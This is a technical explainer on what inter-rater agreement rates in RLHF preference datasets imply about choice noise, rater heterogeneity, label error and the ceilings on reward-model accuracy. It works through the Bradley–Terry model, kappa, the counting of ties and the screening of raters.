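# What Agreement Between Raters in AI Preference Datasets Shows About Noise in Their Choices

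## Preference pairs, agreement rates and the Bradley–Terry model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' output. A developer generates two responses to a prompt and asks a person, called a *rater*, which one is better. The prompt and its two responses are a *preference pair*. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any response a numerical score, and then adjusts the original model so that its responses score higher. An influential early version appeared in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where raters compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Developers now apply the method mostly to text.

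In most published figures, two raters judging the same pair choose the same response about 60 to 75 percent of the time, where random choice would give 50 percent. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 62 percent for a single overall judgement, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 73 percent among its training raters. How a developer should handle the disagreement depends on its cause. Collecting more labels will average out errors if raters make mistakes or are inconsistent, but if they want different things from a response, it will only give a more precise estimate of an average preference that may suit few of them.

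### One pair, from screen to training label

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. In one pair, the post is by a dog owner whose neighbourhood is overrun with fleas. The rater, an hourly contractor who has passed a training round, reads each summary before seeing the post and writes down what it seems to mean. The rater then reads the post, in which the owner reports that every common treatment has failed except a drug called Comfortis and worries about its side effects. According to summary A, the fleas are growing resistant to most products, including Comfortis, while according to summary B, nothing works. Both are wrong about the one drug that works, so the rater must decide which summary is less misleading and record, on a nine-point scale, how confident they are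 that one is better than the other.

If the rater slightly prefers summary B, the training record contains only the post, the two summaries and the choice of B. The training formula doesn't include the rater's confidence, so a hesitant vote for B affects the reward model as much as an emphatic one.

Other developers vary this procedure. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful when their job was to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest stated preference and treated the rest as binary labels of equal weight. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses at a time and were encouraged to mark ties where the quality seemed similar. A ranking of nine responses yields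 36 pairs, but because one person labels them all in one sitting, they provide much less information than 36 separate judgements.

Even when several raters judge a pair, their judgements are usually combined into one label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA does this. Three to five raters judge each pair, and NVIDIA averages the three ratings that are closest together. If those three are still far apart, it excludes the pair from the dataset.

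### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952; sports analysts use it to rank players from the results of their matches. In RLHF the two responses are the players and the rater's choice is the result. Write *p* for the *choice probability*, the chance that a randomly drawn rater, on one occasion, picks response A over response B. The model assumes that each response has a score, *r*, and that

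$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If response A has a score of 2 and response B has a score of 1, the gap is 1, e⁻¹ is about 0.37, and *p* is 1/1.37, or 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same choices. A reward model's score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another of its scores.

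Training uses this formula to infer scores from choices. For each pair, the developer computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the rater chose. If the reward model scores flea summary A one point above B, it gives B a probability of 0.27. The rater chose B, so the penalty is 1.31. A vote for A would have made it 0.31. The training step reduces the penalty by raising B's score relative to A's.

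If many raters judged the same pair and a share *p* of them chose A, the average penalty would be lowest at the gap where the formula gives *p*. That gap is log(*p*/(1−*p*)), the log odds of choosing A. For *p* = 0.73, it is about 1, as before.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that a typical preference dataset compares each response with only one other, once, whereas a tournament pits each player against many. A reward model can still estimate scores from such data because it computes them from text, so a label on one pair also shifts the scores of similar responses elsewhere. The probability of 0.73 it gives for a particular pair is therefore an extrapolation, mostly from other pairs. A developer can check such probabilities only in bulk, as Anthropic's researchers did, by grouping held-out pairs with about the same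 score gap and counting how often the rater chose the higher-scoring response.

### Measuring agreement

The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which two different raters choose the same response in the same pair. When most pairs get only one label, developers usually measure agreement on a small subset that more than one rater labels. Stiennon and colleagues gave most of their comparisons to a single rater, to get through more of them, and drew 10 to 20 percent of each rater's questions from a shared pool. When they compare raters with researchers, they leave out every comparison on which either person was indifferent. This probably raises the agreement rate, since people are most likely to be indifferent when the choice is hard. The shared subset can also be a poor sample of the whole dataset. For these reasons, reviewers following the coding guide in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation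 Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) record the measure used and the number of items covered with each agreement value.

An agreement rate of 73 percent and a choice probability of 0.73 are different quantities. The choice probability is the chance that one rater picks a particular response from one pair, whereas the agreement rate is how often two raters pick the same response, averaged over many pairs, some easy and some close.

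Since raters who ignored the responses entirely would still agree half the time, researchers often report a *chance-corrected agreement* instead. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they chose independently, each picking the first and second response as often as the real raters do. If the real raters pick each position half the time, two independent raters would both pick the first response in a quarter of cases and both pick the second in another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. An agreement rate of 73 percent then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.46. Agreement rates of 60 to 75 percent give kappas of 0.20 to 0.50.

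Labels are not always balanced between the first and second response. Shuffling the order of the responses, as *Command A* (2025) reports doing in its evaluations, keeps the better response from appearing more often on one side, but raters can still favour a side. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports a skew of 1.78 to 1 towards the second response in MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair. Leaving ties aside, a skew like that raises chance agreement to 54 percent and lowers the kappa for the same 73 percent agreement to 0.41.

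Some papers report a weighted kappa, which treats "slightly better" against "much better" as a smaller disagreement than a reversed preference. Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.89 is a weighted kappa computed after they discarded outlying answers, so it cannot be compared with a raw agreement rate. Kappa rescales the agreement rate and adds no information about why raters differ, so a kappa of 0.46 does not mean that 46 percent of choices are sincere and the rest are guesses.

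### Why two raters choose differently

One reason is that a person's own choice varies. The same rater might pick B when shown the flea pair on Monday and A when shown it again on Friday. This variation in one rater's choices on the same pair is called *choice noise*. It should be greatest where the responses are close, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how raters read, offers some indirect support for this. Raters who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with one another more often, which the researchers take as a sign of indecision. Choice noise can also arise when one response is clearly better. The 2017 study of robots and games assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time however obvious the choice, which would lower *p* for a one-point gap from 0.73 to 0.71 and cap *p* at 0.95. Choice noise need not be purely random,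 either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) is about raters whose judgement shifts with their working conditions.

Raters may also want different things. *Rater heterogeneity* means stable differences between raters in their own choice probabilities for the same pair. Stiennon and colleagues show a pair that split their raters to illustrate how accuracy and coverage can conflict. A rater who cares most about errors could repeatedly choose one summary, while a rater who cares most about completeness repeatedly chooses the other. *Safe RLHF* reports that agreement rose from 62 percent to 69 percent on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety when raters were asked about the two separately. This would be expected if raters had been weighing the two differently, but a narrower question may also be easier to answer.

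Raters sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. They class this as a fault in the instrument rather than a difference in values. Clearer instructions might fix such a fault but would not resolve a difference in values. Both look like rater heterogeneity in the data, because each rater's choices are stable.

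Sometimes neither rater has a preference, but the form requires one anyway. HelpSteer3's six-point scale runs from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction and has no option for a tie. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the eight-point scale Anthropic used had no such option either. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research into "non-attitudes", answers that people give to be cooperative when they hold no opinion. Their example is a routine greeting, which gives a rater hardly anything to prefer. A rater who guesses in such a case produces choice noise, while one who falls back on a habit, such as always picking the longer response, makes perfectly repeatable choices that still reflect no view about which response is better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75 percent of contexts may have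 a weak preference worth training on, but they object that the usual statistical models of choice treat that person and the guesser alike.

### One score per response, and no rater

The Bradley–Terry formula contains a score for A and a score for B, but no term for the rater. When a developer fits it to everyone's pooled labels, the result reflects an average rater who need not correspond to any individual (Raj, 2026, *PEBS*).

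Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry formula is compatible with different sources of disagreement between raters. They first derive it from raters with no choice noise. Each rater adds a personal bias to the score of each response and always picks the response with the higher total. If the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the share of raters who choose A is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. They add that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the choices are random.

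In one workforce of a hundred raters, every rater might pick A with probability 0.73 each time the pair comes up. In another, 73 raters might always pick A and 27 always pick B. With enough raters drawn at random, both workforces produce labels in the ratio 73 to 27 and a fitted score gap of 1. But raters in the first share a mild, unsteady preference for A, while the second has a consistent minority whose preference the trained model will tend to override. Asking the same raters again would reveal the difference, but a dataset with one label per pair has no repeat answers.

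An agreement rate at least draws on two people's choices for each pair. When the rate is 60 to 75 percent, what does that imply about the probability that a rater picks one response over the other? How much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people rather than chance variation in each person's choices?

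## The published agreement rates and how they were measured

*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), a paper on reward models, cites three earlier papers for agreement rates of 60 to 75 percent and concludes that preference datasets contain at least 25 percent noise. That conclusion counts every disagreement as a wrong label. The three papers also measured different things, and only one compared two raters choosing between two responses.

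### Where the range comes from

In the oldest of the three, raters did not judge pairs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed each rater four texts and asked for the best one. In one task the texts continued a passage from a book, and the rater picked the most positive continuation. In another they summarised a Reddit post. Two raters choosing at random would agree on 25 percent of such questions, not 50. To measure agreement, the researchers sent one question in twenty to five raters, drew 100 of those questions and had two authors answer them as well. Two raters picked the same text 38 percent of the time for continuations and 46 percent for summaries. Only the authors' agreement with each other, 62 and 61 percent, falls within Quan's range. (The body of the paper gives 38 and 46 percent as the agreement between authors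 and raters, but the detailed table in its appendix has 44 and 38 percent for that comparison.)

Rescaling these figures for chance, as kappa does, gives 0.17 and 0.28, which would correspond to 59 and 64 percent agreement on a choice between two responses. The same people would probably have agreed more often than that on ordinary pairs, because a rater who picks from four texts usually has to decide between the best two, and those tend to be closer in quality than two texts drawn at random.

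The second paper Quan cites supports the upper end of the range. Stiennon and colleagues found that two raters agreed 72 percent of the time in the training data and 73 percent of the time in the comparisons that tested the final models.

The third citation, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), describes a system that uses language models to simulate human raters. To measure agreement among real raters, the researchers compared one rater's choices with the majority vote of three others and found 66 percent agreement. A majority is steadier than a single vote, so this figure can exceed the agreement between two individuals. Stiennon and colleagues saw this effect when they replaced one rater's choice with the most common choice of three, which raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

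If AlpacaFarm's four raters choose independently, two individuals should agree between 62 and 66 percent of the time, so comparing one rater with a majority of three raises the figure by at most about four percentage points. If every pair of responses was equally hard, 66 percent agreement with the majority implies about 62 percent between two individuals. If raters were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, the figure for two individuals would also be 66 percent, because a rater would be no more likely to agree with a majority than with one other rater.

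Published rates support the range better than the citations given for it do. *Safe RLHF* reports 62 percent agreement for a single overall judgement, near the bottom of the range. *Aya Model* (2024), on a multilingual language model, reports an average of 67.4 percent across five languages, and *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, reports 67 percent. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70 percent for helpfulness. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available training data, reports 72 percent, and Quan's own raters, who judged mostly Chinese dialogues, agreed 74 percent of the time.

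Some figures are well above the range. RMB's raters agreed on 86 percent of pairs when they judged harmlessness. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports over 80 percent agreement between people.

### The early figures side by side

Three other early papers should be considered alongside the ones Quan cites. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to search the web and answer questions with references, and had raters compare its answers. The other two are *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (the InstructGPT paper) and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

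| Work | Who was compared | Agreement | Ties | How researchers chose raters | Size of check; margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Two raters | 38% and 46% (best of four) | No tie option | Dropped those who failed benchmark questions | 100 questions; ±2 |
| | Two authors | 62% and 61% (best of four) | No tie option | – | 100 questions; ±5 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Two raters | 72% (training), 73% (evaluation) | Left out | Kept those who were fast enough and agreed with researchers | ±2 (evaluation) |
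| | Rater and researcher | 77% on one subset, 73% overall | Left out | As above | ±2 and ±3 |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | Two raters | 73% | A tie against a choice counts as half | Paid trial with checked work | About 100 shared tasks |
| | Rater and researcher | 74% | As above | As above | About 100 shared tasks |
| The InstructGPT paper, 2022 | Two training raters | 72.6% | Raters could mark them | Screening test | ±1.5 |
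| | Two held-out raters | 77.3% | Raters could mark them | No screening test | ±1.3 |
| Anthropic's researchers, 2022 | Rater and researcher | 63% | Weakest preferences left out of the dataset | By the quality of their writing | About 320 pairs |
| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | One rater and a majority of three | 66% | No tie option | Over 70% agreement with the authors on a test | Four votes per pair |

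Stiennon and colleagues use ± for one standard error, so their figure of 73 ± 4 percent for two researchers is compatible with anything from about 65 to 81 percent. The error bars in the InstructGPT paper are 95 percent confidence intervals. If its agreement figures follow the same rule, its ±1.5 indicates a much more precise estimate than the same margin from Stiennon and colleagues. For Anthropic's 320 pairs, the standard error is about 2.7 points, which gives an interval of roughly 58 to 68 percent. Anthropic's researchers also suspected that they had drawn a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on those pairs than on the full test set. Differences of two or three points between rows of the table are therefore weak evidence of a real difference in agreement.

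### Agreement with researchers

The 77 percent agreement between raters and researchers reported by Stiennon and colleagues mainly shows how well the raters had learned the researchers' standard. The researchers defined a good summary by their own judgement, and hired raters because they could not judge enough summaries themselves. They drafted instructions after discussing disagreements with a few early hires. New raters then practised on shared examples. After some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept measuring agreement throughout the project and dismissed the weakest performers.

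Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not select them on agreement. They called the resulting 63 percent agreement poor compared with the two OpenAI projects. It could be low because raters were careless or because they were applying their own standard. The researchers told raters that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and raters often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A researcher who tried the links would consistently disagree with even an attentive rater who preferred those responses.

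Raters can share a standard that researchers reject. In the summaries that Ziegler and colleagues checked, two raters agreed with each other 46 percent of the time, two authors 61 percent, and a rater and an author 38 percent. The authors knew that some raters checked a summary's accuracy by looking for sentences copied from the post. Two raters who used this shortcut would tend to agree with each other and disagree with an author who read more closely. The gap between 46 and 38 percent is only about one and a half standard errors, so the example is weak evidence at best.

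Discussion can raise agreement between researchers, so that rate is also not a fixed ceiling. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 73 percent of comparisons without discussion and about 95 percent when they had discussed them. The two figures are not comparable, because people who have conferred no longer give independent judgements.

A similar problem arises when researchers compare AI judges with people. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people rated 900 single responses, with about five people rating each one. Alpha, a chance-corrected statistic like kappa, was 0.32 between one person and the average of the others, and 0.58 between OpenAI's o3 model and the average person. The researchers took this as support for using the model as a judge. But one person's ratings reflect that person's own tastes and mistakes, which averaging largely removes. A model can therefore match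 the average better than most individuals do without judging any single response better.

### How researchers count ties

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs. They pick the same response in 65 pairs and opposite responses in 20. In the remaining 15, one marks a tie while the other picks a response. Stiennon and colleagues would leave out those 15 pairs and report 65 out of 85, or 76 percent. Nakano and colleagues would give each one half a point and report 72.5 percent. Counting them as disagreements would give 65 percent. The same choices can therefore produce results that span most of the range that Quan quotes.

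Half a point is a reasonable compromise when only one rater marks a tie, because a forced choice would produce the same score on average if the undecided rater tossed a coin. The two methods differ when both raters mark a tie. *How Far Can Camels Go?* had raters compare 119 pairs of outputs and gave a full point whenever both reached the same verdict, including a tie. Without a tie option, two undecided raters tossing coins would have matched only half the time. The paper's 72 percent agreement rate therefore includes some shared ties that a forced choice would have turned into guesses.

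Allowing ties also changes what an agreement percentage means, because two raters with three options agree less often by chance than two raters with two. The lowest of the five figures in *Aya Model* is for Serbian, where the raters agreed on 57 percent of prompts with a kappa of 0.3. The Aya model won 32.5 percent of comparisons in one round of rating and 33 percent in the other. If it had lost all the rest, chance agreement would have been 56 percent and kappa almost zero. A kappa of 0.3 makes sense only if many verdicts were ties, so the Serbian raters' 57 percent reflects more agreement beyond chance than the same figure would on a form with two options.

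Without a tie option, raters must choose even when they see almost no difference between two responses. Dubois and colleagues noticed that some of their pairs differed only in punctuation. They told raters to mark one response as "slightly better" in such cases, and raters chose that option for about 18 percent of pairs. The researchers then treated these answers as ordinary preferences. If they had left out pairs where either rater was indifferent, as Stiennon and colleagues did, their 66 percent agreement rate would probably have been higher.

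### Close pairs and easy questions

The choice of pairs affects agreement rates at least as much as the treatment of ties. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement with researchers ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the most proficient raters on the easiest. Both rater skill and pair difficulty differ between those two figures. The researchers' agreement with each other shows the effect of the pairs more clearly, because only the type of comparison varied. It rose from about 65 percent when both summaries came from the same trained model to about 80 percent when one came from a weaker model and the other from the person who wrote the post.

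The same logic helps explain the high figure from Zheng and colleagues. They built a benchmark of 80 questions to separate strong chatbots from weak ones, and collected about 3,000 expert votes on the answers. Developers gathering training data often draw both responses from one model instead, as Dubois and colleagues did. Such pairs should produce less agreement, even among the same experts.

Agreement may also fall as the models being rated improve. Anthropic's researchers found that their reward model predicted choices less accurately when it had given both responses high scores. They suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart, but add that the model had also seen fewer such examples and that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. If raters have the same difficulty, agreement will decline even with the same people and instructions.

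Subject matter also affects agreement. Across HREF's eleven categories of instruction, agreement ranges from 59.5 to 74.3 percent, measured by a leave-one-out method that compares each of four raters with the rest. The Aya figures range from 57 percent in Serbian to 77 percent in Russian, but the model Aya was compared with also varied by language, and each figure is based on only 100 prompts.

Agreement rates also vary between datasets on similar topics. RMB's raters reached 86 percent on harmlessness, whereas raters in *Safe RLHF* reached 67 percent on safety. RMB's raters, all students, received a list of features that a good response to each prompt might have, and picked the five that mattered most before making a decision. Quan tested a similar idea by randomly dividing 200 pairs of responses into two groups. Three raters compared the responses in one group with no preparation. In the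 other group, raters first scored each response on five qualities, such as readability and logic, and then gave an overall preference. Agreement on the overall preference was higher in the second group, and because the division was random, easier pairs are unlikely to explain the difference.

Raters disagree even when they judge slowly and carefully. Nakano and colleagues had raters spend about ten minutes on each comparison. The form let them mark which claims in each answer had support from a reliable reference, and the instructions listed criteria in order of priority. Two raters still agreed only 73 percent of the time, close to the figure for short summaries of Reddit posts.

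### Screening the raters

Most developers test raters before hiring them, and the tests tend to favour agreement. Dubois and colleagues had five of their paper's authors judge a set of pairs, kept 25 on which a majority agreed, and gave these to 34 candidates. They hired the 16 who agreed with these authors more than 70 percent of the time. HREF's raters had to get at least 9 out of 10 easily distinguishable pairs right, and 16 of about 50 candidates joined the final group.

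Tests like these are good at screening out people who guess. Someone choosing at random would pass the AlpacaFarm test about 2 percent of the time. The tests are worse at separating candidates who differ moderately. A candidate who agrees with the authors on 65 percent of such pairs in the long run would pass about 31 percent of the time, and one who agrees on 75 percent would pass about 73 percent of the time. The test also doesn't distinguish a careless candidate from a careful one who wants something different from a response, since both lose marks for disagreeing with the authors.

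Dubois and colleagues continued screening raters after hiring them. They stopped working with one rater who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, and deleted that person's labels. Removing an outlier raises the agreement rate even though the remaining raters' choices stay the same. With 16 raters doing equal work, each person is in one-eighth of all possible pairs of raters. If the other 15 agree with one another 66 percent of the time and with the outlier 50 percent of the time, the average agreement rate is 64 percent before the outlier is removed and 66 percent after.

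The effect of screening is harder to see in comparisons of published figures. OpenAI chose the InstructGPT training raters partly for their agreement with researchers, using a flexible cutoff of 75 percent. These raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without a screening test, and those raters agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time. If the published margins of error are right, the difference is too large to be explained by sampling error.

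One possible reason is that OpenAI also screened for people who could recognise harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and such people need not agree more about which response is best. The two groups may also have judged different material. The unscreened raters produced no training data and compared the outputs of finished models, some much stronger than others, which could have made their choices easier.

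## What an agreement rate implies about choice probabilities

Suppose two raters from the same pool judge the same pair without conferring, and neither can mark a tie. If each picks response A with probability *p*, they both pick A with probability *p*² and both pick B with probability (1−*p*)². The chance that they agree is therefore

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$$

If 73 percent of raters favoured the same response in each pair (*p* = 0.73), two randomly chosen raters would agree only 61 percent of the time.

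A dataset contains many pairs, each with its own *p*, and its agreement rate *a* averages over them:

$$a = 1 - 2 \times \text{average of } p(1-p)$$

The product *p*(1−*p*) measures how divided raters are over a pair. It is 0 when they all choose the same response and 0.25 when they split evenly. An agreement rate of 73 percent means that the product averages 0.135 across pairs, but raters could be moderately divided over every pair, or unanimous on some and evenly split on others.

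The average agreement rate shows what happens on each pair only at the extremes. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, illustrate this with a large set of coins of unknown bias, each flipped twice. If the four possible results (HH, HT, TH and TT) are equally common, almost every coin must be fair, because biased coins would produce more matches. Similarly, 50 percent agreement would mean that every pair is a toss-up, and 100 percent would mean that raters never differ, but published rates lie in between.

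Measuring *p* directly would take many raters per pair. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) define the choice probability the same way in *Judging with Confidence* and note that most datasets have too few raters to estimate it reliably. To test their method, they used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash model in place of raters, collecting up to ten votes per pair under randomly chosen personas.

### Different datasets with the same agreement rate

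If every pair is equally hard, the equation has a single solution for the more popular response:

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

At 73 percent agreement, *p* is 0.84, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of about 1.65.

Agreement is also 73 percent in a dataset where raters choose at random on 54 percent of pairs and are unanimous on the other 46 percent. Two raters agree on half of the first group and all of the second, which gives 27 + 46 = 73 percent. More than half the labels in this dataset carry no information about which response raters prefer, and the rest are perfectly reliable. When all pairs are equally hard, as in the earlier dataset, every label carries some information but none is certain.

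Real datasets are presumably less tidy than either case. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and score gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, a standard deviation of about 2.4 also produces 73 percent agreement. Some pairs would then be close, some lopsided, and most in between.

| Agreement rate | *p* for the more popular response, if every pair is equally hard | Share of coin-flip pairs, if raters are unanimous on the rest |
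|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.4% | 80% |
| 63% | 75.5% | 74% |
| 73% | 83.9% | 54% |
| 75% | 85.4% | 50% |

### How well a model could predict one rater

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it gives the higher score to the response that a rater chose. The most accurate possible model would always favour the response that more raters choose. If raters choose one response in a pair with probability *p*, this model would be right with probability *p* or 1−*p*, whichever is larger. Its error rate, called the Bayes error, is therefore the average over all pairs of the smaller of the two. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) gives this formula for any task with two labels.

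The agreement rate limits this accuracy from both sides. Write *m* for the margin between the two responses, the difference between *p* and 1−*p*. On a single pair, the best model is right with probability (1 + *m*)/2, and two raters agree with probability (1 + *m*²)/2. Since *m* lies between 0 and 1, *m*² can't exceed *m*, so the best model is at least as accurate as the agreement rate. And since the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, the average margin is at most √(2*a*−1). Together these give

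$$a \;\leq\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\leq\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

When raters agree 73 percent of the time, the best possible accuracy is between 73 and 84 percent. It is 73 percent for the mixture of coin flips and unanimous pairs, 84 percent if all pairs are equally hard, and about 80 percent with the bell curve of score gaps. The first two columns of the table give the limits for other agreement rates.

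A model that has learned which response is more popular could predict a rater's choice better than another rater does. Both raters' choices vary, and the second rater adds error by sometimes picking the less popular response.

### Does 73 percent agreement mean that 27 percent of labels are wrong?

Quan's estimate of at least 25 percent noise depends on this reading. Similar figures are also reported without an agreement rate. In *ROPO*, a method for training on unreliable labels, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write that many studies have observed noise levels of 20 to 40 percent, and they count ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. In *PORT*, a method with the same aim, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) count rater disagreement, hard-to-distinguish pairs and labelling errors as sources of noise. They define noise as the chance that a label reverses the true preference.

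Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each rater independently misses it with the same probability. When two raters disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so 27 disagreements over 100 pairs mean 27 wrong labels out of 200, or 13.5 percent. Sometimes both raters are wrong and agree, which adds another 2.6 percent. The error rate is therefore 16 percent, lower than the 27 percent disagreement rate. This is the same as the equal-difficulty solution, where *p* is 0.84 and 1 − *p* is 0.16.

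Raters who were wrong 20 percent of the time would agree on 68 percent of pairs, which is an ordinary published figure. At 30 percent they would agree on 58 percent of pairs, and at 40 percent on only 52 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The upper half of the 20 to 40 percent range is therefore hard to reconcile with most published agreement rates, if noise means random flips of a right answer.

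Many pairs may have no right answer beyond what most raters choose. A "wrong" label is then one that goes against the majority of the whole pool of raters. The share of "wrong" labels is one minus the best possible accuracy, so at 73 percent agreement it is between 16 and 27 percent. It reaches 27 percent only in the dataset of coin flips and unanimous pairs, where every "wrong" label is on a pair that splits raters evenly, so calling either choice an error is arbitrary.

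Some researchers judge labels by an outside standard, such as factual accuracy. Agreement is weaker evidence about that, because raters can share a mistake. For instance, two of Anthropic's raters who were both fooled by broken web links would agree with each other. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows that the average rater's accuracy can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate, as long as one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. At 73 percent agreement, the limit is about 85 percent, so at least about 15 percent of labels are wrong by the outside standard. The agreement rate sets no useful maximum on the share of wrong labels, since raters who all made the same mistakes would agree perfectly.

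The effect of discarding noisy preference labels depends on where the noise comes from. Liang and colleagues got better results when they discarded the 20 or 30 percent of samples that their model fitted worst, and attributed this to a noise ratio of 20 to 30 percent in preference data. They recommend discarding 20 percent. This corrects the dataset if the discarded labels are errors on pairs where one response is clearly preferred, but if they come from evenly split pairs, removing the labels for one response makes a toss-up look like a clear preference.

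### Does it mean that no reward model can exceed 73 percent accuracy?

Many researchers have treated agreement between people as a ceiling on what a model can achieve. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) found the same idea in journal articles, university lectures and the slides of well-known textbook authors. The idea persisted even though a 2017 review had found 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between their human raters.

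Richie and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation simple enough to check against the limits above. Each item was a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a simulated rater labelled it positive with a probability equal to the logistic function of that number. The number therefore acted as a Bradley–Terry score gap. Two raters each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. The researchers trained a model on the combined training labels and repeated the experiment 100 times.

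On average, kappa was 0.16 between raters and about 0.35 between the model's predictions and the raters' labels. For this setup, the formulas in this section give an agreement rate of 59 percent (a kappa of 0.17) and a best possible accuracy of 67 percent (a kappa of 0.35). The model therefore predicted the labels about as well as the raters' variability allowed, and it agreed with the raters much more than they agreed with each other.

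The result depends on the model having access to the features that influence raters. In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues added a feature that influenced the raters but hid it from the model. When that feature mattered enough, the model's accuracy fell below the raters' agreement. A reward model that can't tell whether a response is factually accurate may have the same problem. The model also tended to do better in runs where the raters agreed more, so agreement was a useful rough guide to its performance.

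So a reward model that matches raters' choices 73 percent of the time, on data with 73 percent agreement, may be perfect or may have as many as 11 percentage points left to gain. An accuracy of 90 percent on the same labels would be suspicious because it exceeds the upper limit of 84 percent. Test labels might have leaked into training, or the developer might have measured agreement on harder pairs than the model faced.

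The ceiling also depends on the labels used for testing. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) distinguishes scoring a model against one randomly chosen rater from scoring it against a majority vote. If three raters judge each pair and the developer keeps the majority choice, the limits on the ceiling at 73 percent agreement become 73 and 93 percent. Voting removes much of the variability when pairs are equally hard, but on evenly split pairs either response is still equally likely to win the vote.

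### What a third and a fourth rater add

It would be natural to expect three raters per pair to reveal whether disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in some pairs. With two options, though, three raters can only be unanimous or split two to one. In a unanimous trio all three pairings of raters agree, and in a split trio one of the three does. If *U* is the share of pairs on which the trio is unanimous, then *a* = *U* + (1−*U*)/3, so

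$$U = \frac{3a - 1}{2}$$

When three raters choose between two options, their unanimity rate is (3 × average pairwise agreement − 1) / 2, so at 73 percent agreement they are unanimous on 59.5 percent of pairs. This holds however difficulty varies, and even if the raters don't choose independently. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three people gave each benchmark item one of two labels, in five languages. The paper reports average pairwise agreement of 89, 94, 87, 77 and 89 percent, for which the formula gives unanimity rates of 83.5, 91, 80.5, 65.5 and 83.5 percent. The reported rates match to within rounding, at 84, 91, 80, 65 and 83 percent. Since either figure can be calculated from the other, a developer who publishes both gives no more information than one who publishes either.

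With a fourth rater, a divided vote can be either three to one or two to two. The table shows how four independent raters would vote in the two datasets with 73 percent agreement.

| Votes | Every pair equally hard | 54% coin flips, 46% unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 50% | 53% |
| 3–1 | 39% | 27% |
| 2–2 | 11% | 20% |

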